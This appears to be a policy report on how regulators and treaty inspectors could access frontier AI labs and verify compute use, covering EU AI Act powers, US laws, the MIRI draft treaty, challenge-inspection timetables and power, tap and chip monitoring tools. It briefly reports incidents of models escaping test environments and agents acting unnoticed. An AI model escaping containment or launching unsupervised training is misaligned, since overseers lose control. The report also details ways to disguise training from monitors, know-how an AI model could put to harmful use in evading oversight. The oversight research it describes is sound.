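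If an AI Office official inspected a company over its chatbot and found a memo about a skipped safety test, the office might be able to use the memo to enforce the AI Act's rules for models. Article 75a allows the office to use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and those rules are part of the Act. But the office has to state the subject of its investigation, and a company would surely challenge an inspection whose stated subject looked like a pretext.

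Even if the approach survived in court, it would be of little use to the AI Office for now. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. The rules that officials could enforce against systems also mostly cover matters such as labelling deepfakes and telling people they are talking to a machine. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, to August 2028.

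Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared a draft of the new powers to those in competition law, and the comparison holds for the final text. In a cartel case, Commission officials can arrive unannounced at a company's offices, copy its files, seal its rooms and ask its staff for explanations. With a court's authorisation, they can also search managers' homes. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lets the Commission inspect premises and demand explanations of a platform's algorithms. Given these powers, it is odd that the Commission can't search a frontier developer for evidence that it lied about a dangerous model.

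The Commission would learn more about what a model can do from remote access to its weights than from an office visit. Remote access also works across borders, because nobody has to enter American territory. To find out what managers knew and when, the Commission would want the power it has in cartel cases to see files before anyone has time to alter or delete them, because a request for information gives the company warning. The Commission has opened a tool for whistleblowers to report violations, which may partly make up for the missing right to question staff, but only if somebody comes forward.

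### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had already acted that week. The 29th was a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted on LinkedIn that weekend about enforcing the Act, which may explain the later date.

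Sources also differ on which companies received which questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, without separating the two groups. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, says the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen indicated to Euractiv that the questions to more than 30 companies were about copyright, and that the developers who received safety questions included some of those with the "most advanced" models. She added that not every provider got a request, since the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Mondaq also distinguishes the copyright recipients from the safety recipients, so the figure of 30 is probably a poor guide to how many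 developers had to answer safety questions.

The safety questions covered what an inspector would most want to know. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they physically protect the infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

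According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". The title is awkward because under Article 75a a company does not have to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, whereas Article 91 has no such voluntary request for models. It says the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. According to Euractiv, the Commission would in practice follow an unanswered request with a second one and fine the company only if it ignored that too.

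The companies replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

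She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, more questions won't help much, since a developer can answer every question honestly and still leave out an incident it never noticed. The Act appears to provide evaluations for this situation, where the information is insufficient even though the company has cooperated. Virkkunen mentioned a formal investigation as a possible next step, but nothing she described went beyond asking for information.

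ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has gained access to two frontier models, but it waited far longer for one than for the other. The Commission could avoid such differences by setting a deadline in a decision under Article 92, with a fine for missing it.

The AI Office is also interested in access that companies have granted by contract. On 27 November it invited proposals for an online workshop on embedded evaluations, to be held in January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the topics include the grounds on which a developer may redact or delay a report, how to resolve disputes about an evaluation's scope, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors gave the company a strong position on the first two. A standard backed by the regulator could improve the evaluators' bargaining position, even if the Commission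 never issued a formal demand.

### What US law compels

US state laws mostly require frontier developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Both laws allow the state to penalize a developer for a false statement, but neither provides for officials to visit the lab or test a model, so the state may have no way to discover that a statement is false.

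Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits of developers from 2028. An outsider will then check the developer's account of events. This is still not a right of entry, because access goes to an auditor rather than the state. The effect of the duty will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor can insist on seeing logs, weights and messages. If the developer chooses and pays, as companies usually do with financial audits, the auditor will have the same reason to worry about future business as under a voluntary contract.

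Two California bills deal with the people who would do such work. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. That might make audits more trustworthy, but it wouldn't oblige any developer to have one. Neither bill would have given state officials a right to enter a lab or test a model.

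The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has the strongest compulsory powers in the United States. It can order a company to answer questions in a special report, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. In an investigation, it can also use a civil investigative demand to require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

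An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC can take testimony under oath from an engineer at a frontier developer, whereas the European Commission can't make that engineer answer questions about a model. The FTC also has an obvious basis for a case, since a company that publicly promises a safety test and then skips it may have deceived its customers.

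But the FTC's authority comes from general laws about unfair and deceptive business practices. It has no mandate to decide whether a model is too dangerous, and its statute gives it no equivalent of the EU's power to demand a working model and test it without the company watching. The FTC could obtain the records of a safety test and question the people who ran it. It would probably need the developer's cooperation to rerun the test, unless a judge read its power to demand documents very broadly.

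## Access under a treaty, from routine visits to challenge inspections

A treaty could give American and Chinese officials the right to enter data centers in each other's countries. The proposals differ mainly in how much inspectors could see. Under the least intrusive design, inspectors would continuously monitor each country's declared data centers. Challenge inspections would also let them visit undeclared sites at short notice. The most intrusive design would station foreign inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read the staff's messages and code.

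In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They are researchers at MIRI who want to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans. They admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, but their draft sets specific limits, deadlines and voting rules, so readers can work out what each kind of access would involve.

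### Continuous monitoring of declared data centers

The MIRI draft would give each country 120 days to bring every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would have to give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead.

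The figure of 16 chips follows from the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues measure a training run by its total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). They would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could evade the approval rule, but would find it impractical to train a prohibited model. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model.

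A developer planning a run between the two limits would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. They could not take storage devices or data out of the building. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

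Resident inspectors, cameras and measuring devices would continuously monitor the chips themselves. If the technical body could not establish that a facility's chips were doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off. This is a sensible rule because the owner bears the consequences of muddled records, and inspectors don't have to prove that the records conceal a violation.

Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues. An intact seal on a container of uranium is good evidence that the uranium is still inside, but a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. A camera in a data center can show that nobody has removed the chips, but inspectors need measurements and records for everything else.

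The draft makes an exception for sensitive facilities, such as the data centers of militaries and intelligence agencies. Foreign inspectors would get less physical access to them, and more of the verification would be automated. Neither military would be likely to accept the treaty without this exception, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so in these facilities.

### The chemical weapons procedure, hour by hour

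Monitoring declared sites doesn't cover a site that a country leaves off its list. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore supplements its routine inspections of declared plants with challenge inspections, which can take inspectors to any facility in a member state, declared or not. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of an expert workshop, describes them as a "safety net" against secret production. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the full procedure, which is surprisingly slow for a short-notice inspection.

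A member state starts the process by sending a request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. The request must include the country, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation, and the information that led to the suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The OPCW must tell the inspected state where the site is at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. No inspector may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state. The requesting state can send an observer, who may stay in touch with their embassy and advise the inspectors but sees only what the inspected state allows.

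Next, the two sides have to agree on a perimeter, the boundary of the area where the host must give access. The requesting state proposes one, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through existing security fences. If the host state objects, it has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose an alternative. The alternative must contain the whole of the original area, so the host can only move the line outward, which keeps the inspectors farther from the buildings while they wait.

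The host must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, even if the two sides have not agreed where it should run. If they still disagree after another 72 hours of negotiation at the site, the host's version becomes final. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival, the sum of these two periods, and can use all of that time without breaking the rules.

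Exit monitoring is supposed to stop the host from emptying the site in the meantime. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring, using their own logs, photographs and video. They may inspect departing vehicles, although the host can limit what they see, and may take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. But they may not search people leaving the site, or their private cars. This is reasonable for chemical weapons, since a nerve agent plant is too large to smuggle out that way.

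Inside the site, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, nights included, unless the host agrees to extend it. The inspectors' report must assess how well the host cooperated, so there is a record if the host exploits every delay.

Most declared facilities have a much tighter schedule. The host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country, and the briefing and discussion before entry may take no more than three hours. With the minimum notice, inspectors can enter a declared plant 39 hours after the host learns of the inspection, compared with up to 120 hours for an undeclared one. Declared plants take less time partly because their perimeters are already agreed, but the effect is that the convention gives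 the most time to a state that has hidden its plant.

### What the MIRI draft changes

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those for chemical weapons but made them much faster. The suspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the executive council's call for an inspection. During that time, other countries could watch the site and inspect people as well as vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting and the inspected state would have to approve the inspectors, and the technical body would keep lists of approved people ready. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues set no limit on how long each may last.

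MIRI's proposal exists in two versions with different voting rules for inspections. *Article X*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a majority of the executive council. Scher and colleagues require consensus, and their council would start with only two members, the United States and China, so each could veto any inspection on its own soil. A majority rule would remove that veto only after other countries had joined, since one vote out of two isn't a majority.

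This reverses the chemical rule, under which an inspection happens unless a large majority objects, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. It is hard to imagine China or the United States voting to send inspectors to its own secret data center, so the two countries that matter most for frontier AI would be the hardest to inspect without their consent.

A suspected state could also get more than 24 hours' warning. If it sits on the council, it would hear about the request before the vote, and so before the 24 hours begin. If the accuser first used the draft's procedure for settling disputes, the suspected state would get five days to explain itself. With the 24 hours added, it could have 144 hours of warning, more than under the chemical timetable. A careful accuser would go straight to the council instead.

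Getting inspectors into the country can also be difficult. The workshop that Tucker describes used a fictional case in which the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors. Only two airlines flew to the country each day, with ten free seats per flight, so the last inspectors would have left a day after the first. In May 2025, 20 of the OPCW's 193 member states had given it no usable information on visas for inspectors, and 51 had not designated points of entry, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). An AI treaty with continuous monitoring would make access easier because some inspectors would already live in the country.

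Whether 20 inspections a year are enough depends on the size of the hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Only a limited number of buildings in a country could have the power supply for 10,000 chips, so 20 visits would cover a good number of them, but they would achieve very little against clusters that fit in an ordinary office.

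### Both timetables at a suspected data center

Suppose satellite images and a tip from a technician point to an undeclared data center with 10,000 H100s. The host state learns of the inspection at 8 a.m. on a Monday. For the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, assume the state gets the minimum notice and then uses all the time it is allowed.

| Time | Chemical timetable | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
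| Monday, 8 a.m. | Host learns the location | Council calls the inspection; searches at the exits may begin |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | Inspectors land | |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Host must begin recording vehicles that leave | Host must grant access |
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | Deadline for the host to propose another perimeter | |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Inspectors reach the perimeter and take over exit monitoring | |
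| Saturday, 8 a.m. | Host must grant access | |
| Following Tuesday, 8 p.m. | Inspection ends unless the host extends it | No fixed end |

Under the chemical timetable, five days pass between notice and entry. If 10,000 H100s ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for 16 of them, they would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. The operator could start a prohibited run after hearing of the inspection, finish it the next day, copy the model to another site and spend the remaining time erasing the traces. With 24 hours' notice, the same cluster would fall just short of 10^24 FLOP before inspectors arrived.

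The chips are the evidence most likely to survive. An operator with eight chips to a server would have to remove 1,250 servers, and exit monitoring is meant to catch a convoy that size. The cooling equipment and power lines would be even harder to remove. Records of electricity use should also survive if a separate power company holds them, though a government that controls the company could alter them. The network cables between the chips may offer a clue to what the chips were used for, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

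A small cluster of a hundred chips, by contrast, fits in 13 servers, which a single truck could carry away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, nobody has to record departing vehicles for the first 24 hours after notice, and for the next 24 hours the host may keep the records itself.

The digital evidence would be in much greater danger. The operator could delete job logs, training data and checkpoints within hours, or overwrite them beyond recovery. It could also send a copy of the finished model out over the network, so exit monitoring at a data center would have to include the data cables. The chemical rules cover vehicles but not cables, and an employee could carry a model past the inspectors in a pocket. The MIRI draft allows inspectors to search that employee, but its article on challenge inspections doesn't mention the network connection either.

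Some digital evidence might survive anyway. The operator could forget a backup, or a customer elsewhere might have kept copies of messages. A data center with 10,000 warm chips and no logs would also look very suspicious. But inspectors couldn't count on finding records that showed what the chips had computed. The shorter deadline wouldn't change this much, since 24 hours is plenty of time to delete files. It would mainly help by leaving less time to remove hardware and increasing the chance of catching a run in progress.

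A treaty that relies on challenge inspections should therefore ban things that are hard to hide in a few days. The MIRI draft makes an undeclared cluster of this size a violation in itself, so inspectors could prove a violation by finding the chips, without reading any logs. If the treaty restricted only what the chips could be used for, the operator might claim that they had been used for weather forecasting, and the inspectors would need the records that had disappeared to check that claim.

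### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

In July 2025 the OPCW confirmed that no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) says that a gas cylinder dropped from a Syrian government helicopter killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018, and calls requesting a challenge inspection "uncharted territory".

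The OPCW's explanation is that governments have found other ways to get answers. The convention's drafters had a different security environment in mind, and for the past decade member states have asked the organisation for ad hoc missions instead. It has carried these out in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain, and recently created an Office of Special Missions to run them. Governments still seem to prefer other methods. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

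Tucker gives less flattering reasons why governments hesitate to request challenge inspections. They worry that the accused state will retaliate with its own request. They also want to protect their intelligence sources, which is difficult when a request has to explain the suspicion. In the workshop's fictional case, part of the evidence was an intercepted phone call between two plant managers, and citing the call would have revealed the interception. A request is also a public accusation. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, complained in 2002 that some countries treated challenge inspections as an abuse of political power.

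An inspection may also find nothing. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to discover a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. He warned that a botched first inspection could damage the credibility of the whole convention. Several countries, including Britain, India and the United States, had held trial inspections by then, but with teams of only about ten people, far fewer than a large site might need.

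Challenge inspections may deter violations even if nobody requests one. A government may have decided against building a secret plant because inspectors could come, and nobody would ever know. But after only five years without a request, some officials and analysts already feared that the procedure would lose its deterrent effect unless somebody used it, and by the time of the OPCW's 2025 report it had gone unused for 28 years.

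An AI treaty would probably have the same problem. Evidence of a hidden data center is likely to come from an informant or an intercepted message, which a government would be very reluctant to reveal. Retaliation would be an even greater worry between the United States and China, since each has frontier developers that the other would want to inspect. It would be unwise to build an AI treaty around challenge inspections, because governments may be too nervous to request them. Routine access avoids most of these difficulties because no government has to make an accusation to get it.

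### Foreign inspectors inside the lab

Whole-Lab Inspection, the August 2026 proposal by AI Frontiers to put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's labs, would make almost all access routine. The inspectors would have broad access to offices and data centers and could question employees. They would have read-only access to the lab's messages, code and records. AI Frontiers compares this to seeing what a company's head of information security can see, without having an operator's powers.

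Read-only access protects both the lab and the inspector. An inspector who could edit code or stop a job could sabotage a rival's lab, and even an honest one would get the blame the next time a training run crashed.

The inspectors would use this access to enforce a slowdown in AI development. To check compliance with a ban on AI systems designing their successors without human involvement, they would first see whether the jobs using the most computing power were research into stronger models. They could also check how long AI agents worked unsupervised and whether agents had started training runs themselves. To check compliance with limits on post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training, they could examine which skills the training data was meant to improve.

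The MIRI draft contains a smaller version of this idea, in which American and Chinese auditors could work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs, and interview researchers. The researchers' home state could supervise the interviews, which would make frank answers less likely.

AI Frontiers argues that verifying limits on AI development is "completely feasible with low-tech methods" and needs no new inventions. This is right about access. Most AI companies, it reports, already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their computing jobs. An administrator can give an inspector permission to read these records. Scher and colleagues also want to start with human inspectors, because they expect that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring.

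It would be harder for the inspectors to know whether they could trust what they read. The company runs the systems that produce the logs and, with its government's support, could leave out some jobs or label them as something harmless. Even OpenAI, which had agreed to the Hugging Face investigation, at first supplied incomplete transcripts. Inspectors on site would make deception much harder, because employees would have to maintain a consistent false story in front of them for months. But to be sure that the logs were complete, the inspectors would have to compare them with an independent measurement of what the chips had done, and the tools for this exist only in part.

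A lab's messages, code and keystrokes would also overwhelm any inspection team, so AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors use AI to search them, either the company's own agents or "trusted external AIs". Inspectors who use the company's agents would be relying on the company to find its own violations. An outside AI would need to be good enough to recognise forbidden research, and both governments would have to trust it with the secrets of their best labs. The Hugging Face investigators already had doubts about the judgment of the AI agents they used. For this task, the proposal does seem to need better technology than inspectors have.

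How well inspectors can verify compliance also depends on the type of rule. Existing methods are enough to check which jobs used the most computing power. But AI Frontiers also proposes that inspectors measure how much more capable a model becomes after post-training and block its release if the increase is too large. To do this, inspectors would have to run the model or trust the company's test results, and nobody can yet measure a model's abilities reliably enough to settle a dispute between two governments.

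American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand for more than two decades, according to AI Frontiers. Rivals can therefore accept inspectors at their most sensitive sites, but this access was much narrower than Whole-Lab Inspection would require. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh and scan trucks leaving the missile factory, but the treaty did not let them go inside, as Scher and colleagues note. The closest precedents for permanent inspectors with full access are domestic, such as the two federal inspectors stationed at each American nuclear power plant.

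The proposal also covers only the labs inspectors know about. To find others, AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the declared chips, and using satellite images and data on electricity use as a further check. This needs no new technology either, but it needs cooperation from companies in several countries and good records of chips sold years ago. The proposal is about access to AI companies, so it would have to be extended to cover a model that an army trained in its own data center.

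## Tools for checking chips and computing work

Inspectors inside a data center have to find out whether the chips did the work the company reported, and whether they also did work it left out. Cameras, power meters, cable taps, security features in chips and repeat runs of the company's jobs can each supply part of the answer. Most of these tools exist only as designs or laboratory tests, and the ones that are ready reveal the least about what the chips computed.

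### Adding up the computing work

The earlier example of compute accounting used chip-days, but laws and treaty drafts set their compute limits in operations. Inspectors therefore also have to estimate how many operations the chips performed in that time.

As an illustration, take an imaginary data center with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their top speed, a share known as utilisation. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they would perform:

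20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.07 × 10^25 operations

If the company reports jobs that add up to 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about 5.7 × 10^24 are unexplained. That is enough for five training runs at the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

But it would be too early to accuse the company, because an error of five percentage points in utilisation moves the total by about 2.6 × 10^24. The gap shrinks to about 3.1 × 10^24 if the chips averaged 35% and grows to about 8.3 × 10^24 if they averaged 45%. At 29% it disappears, so the company could explain the entire gap by saying that its chips ran less efficiently than the inspectors assumed.

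Inspectors would have to miscount by 2,500 chips to cause an error as large as those five percentage points. It is much easier to count the chips in a building than to determine how heavily they were used.

### Counting chips and keeping them in place

Inspectors can already count chips and use cameras and seals to keep the count valid, if the host lets them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

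They also warn against watching only the biggest sites. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several locations, so a few data centers with 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run that none could manage alone. Inspectors would then have to count chips at many more places.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that AI inspectors should hold seals to the same standard as nuclear inspectors do, under which the inspected side may be able to open a container but can't hide that it did. This is harder in data centers than in uranium stores because technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts. Inspectors at a large site would therefore have to investigate many seals broken during routine repairs.

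Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. Servers at known places would send the chip a message and time its reply, and a fast enough reply would show that the chip was nearby. This needs no visit and can reveal only the chip's general location, which a military might prefer. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors can rely on this method.

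### What power and heat reveal

Every operation uses energy, so a data center's electricity consumption limits how much work it can have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates rough power monitoring as deployable now, and notes that infrared cameras can detect the heat of undeclared data centers from a distance. But high electricity use could come from AI training or a climate simulation. The survey, which came out in April 2026, found no published study of how often power-based detection of training would raise false alarms. Researchers have since run several tests.

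For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

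The researchers disguised the training in four ways. The software still detected at least 99% of it in three cases, but only 48% to 88% in the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the fourth rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would make training more expensive.

Software trained to recognize known ways of disguising forbidden work may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by recording an H200 GPU's supply current only during permitted work, then flagging anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

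At that rate, the 20,000 chips in the example above would set off about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but a real system would need to combine signals before anyone investigated.

The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left a type of permitted work out of the recordings, the monitor raised alarms whenever the chip did that work, so inspectors would notice the mistake. Contaminated recordings were more dangerous because they could make the monitor miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording session closely.

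A power meter on the cable into the building would be easier to install and protect than thousands of sensors on chips. During large training runs, power use drops about once a second, when the chips finish a burst of calculation and exchange results. The meter can pick up this regular rhythm, which inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar to follow the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

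The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. Small-scale experiments suggested that the disguise would also force the operator to use roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power readings were simulated rather than measured in a real data center, and other work with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm.

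For compute accounting, inspectors need to know how much work took place as well as what kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a perfect, tamper-proof power meter would fail to rule out. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings. In simplified form, the limit is:

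largest hidden work = uncertainty about the energy that the reported work and overhead used ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the reported work leaves free. The smaller of these two limits, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the period, is what the researchers call β.

A power meter alone is a poor way to check a company's computing work. In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. Hidden work can exceed capacity because capacity depends on the number format, and the hidden work might use a faster one. The worst case combines the least favourable value of every uncertain quantity, and a real machine may not be able to reach them all at once. But the researchers also found a schedule that could hide work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity.

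Power monitoring becomes much more useful when inspectors can impose other restrictions and rerun the reported work to measure its energy use. Under the tightest conditions, β, the fraction of computing that could be hidden, fell to 0.059. The imaginary data center could perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations in a month at full speed, so at that fraction about 3.1 × 10^24 operations could be hidden. If the power readings were normal, inspectors could conclude that at least part of the 5.7 × 10^24 gap came from their guess about utilisation. They still couldn't rule out three hidden runs at the limit in MIRI's draft.

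### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data that passes through a cable. Taps between chips could give inspectors direct evidence of a computation, because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training. Taps on the building's external cables would show whether the results of undeclared work had left the site.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap designed for the boundary of a data center. For all data entering or leaving, the tap calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal their content. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the company keeps the data. The inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the company's account.

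Inspectors don't need to check much of the traffic to catch widespread false reporting. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they check *k* at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 random checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand, however much data passes through the tap. The chance drops to about 27% if only one record in ten thousand is false. Random checks are therefore good at catching a company that routinely lies about its work, but much worse at finding a small amount of crucial data.

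Companies would worry that a device with access to all their traffic could spy on them. Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by splitting the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so the company gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive and can check that it contains only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

The designers had not built a demonstration device when they published the design, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. The device would also need guards or cameras around the building to make sure that no other connection existed. It would make a forbidden model hard to take out of the building, but would not directly prevent anyone from training one inside.

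Taps between the chips would address the training itself, but Cankaya and colleagues left them to later work. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests keeping these taps simple enough for people to inspect physically and leaving the complicated analysis to other computers. The engineering firm Amodo Design is prototyping taps and repeat computation, according to the description of *Fides*, an open-source program for testing the software side of a tap. Amodo also hosted the H200 chips in the current-sensor tests.

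Inspectors could also limit how much data the cables carry instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but very slow external ones. The slow connections could carry written answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. The hardware would need only minor changes, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The main risk is that developers find ways to train with much less communication, which would weaken the restriction.

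### Security features inside the chips

Chips already record their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to separate training from other work on nine models of Nvidia chips. Their software was right 98.2% of the time overall, and 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest disguised work. Nobody has to install a sensor, but the operator's own software collects the readings, so inspectors can't rely on them until chip makers protect them against falsification. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in November 2026 that such protection did not yet exist.

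Inspectors could determine a chip's utilisation from a counter that recorded every operation and could not be falsified. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they were designed for finding faults and are accessible through software that the operator may control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

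Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100 and B200, can also run a program in a protected area and issue a signed certificate of the code they loaded. Nvidia calls this Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to show that the model a company tested is the same one it trained or released, without revealing the weights. But few people can use it to check a commercial model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer it through the interfaces customers use to reach models. It estimated that companies could comply with a legal requirement to run inference in protected areas within two to three years.

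A certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip that issues it. China would have to believe that an American designer had not built in a way to forge certificates, and the United States would have to believe the same of a Chinese designer. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking chip designs and factories, which concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update can't repair hardware that someone has altered.

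Scher and Thiergart propose adding a separate guard processor to existing chips. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. Using existing chips would avoid waiting for new generations of chips, but both sides would still have to trust the guard.

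### Re-running samples of the work

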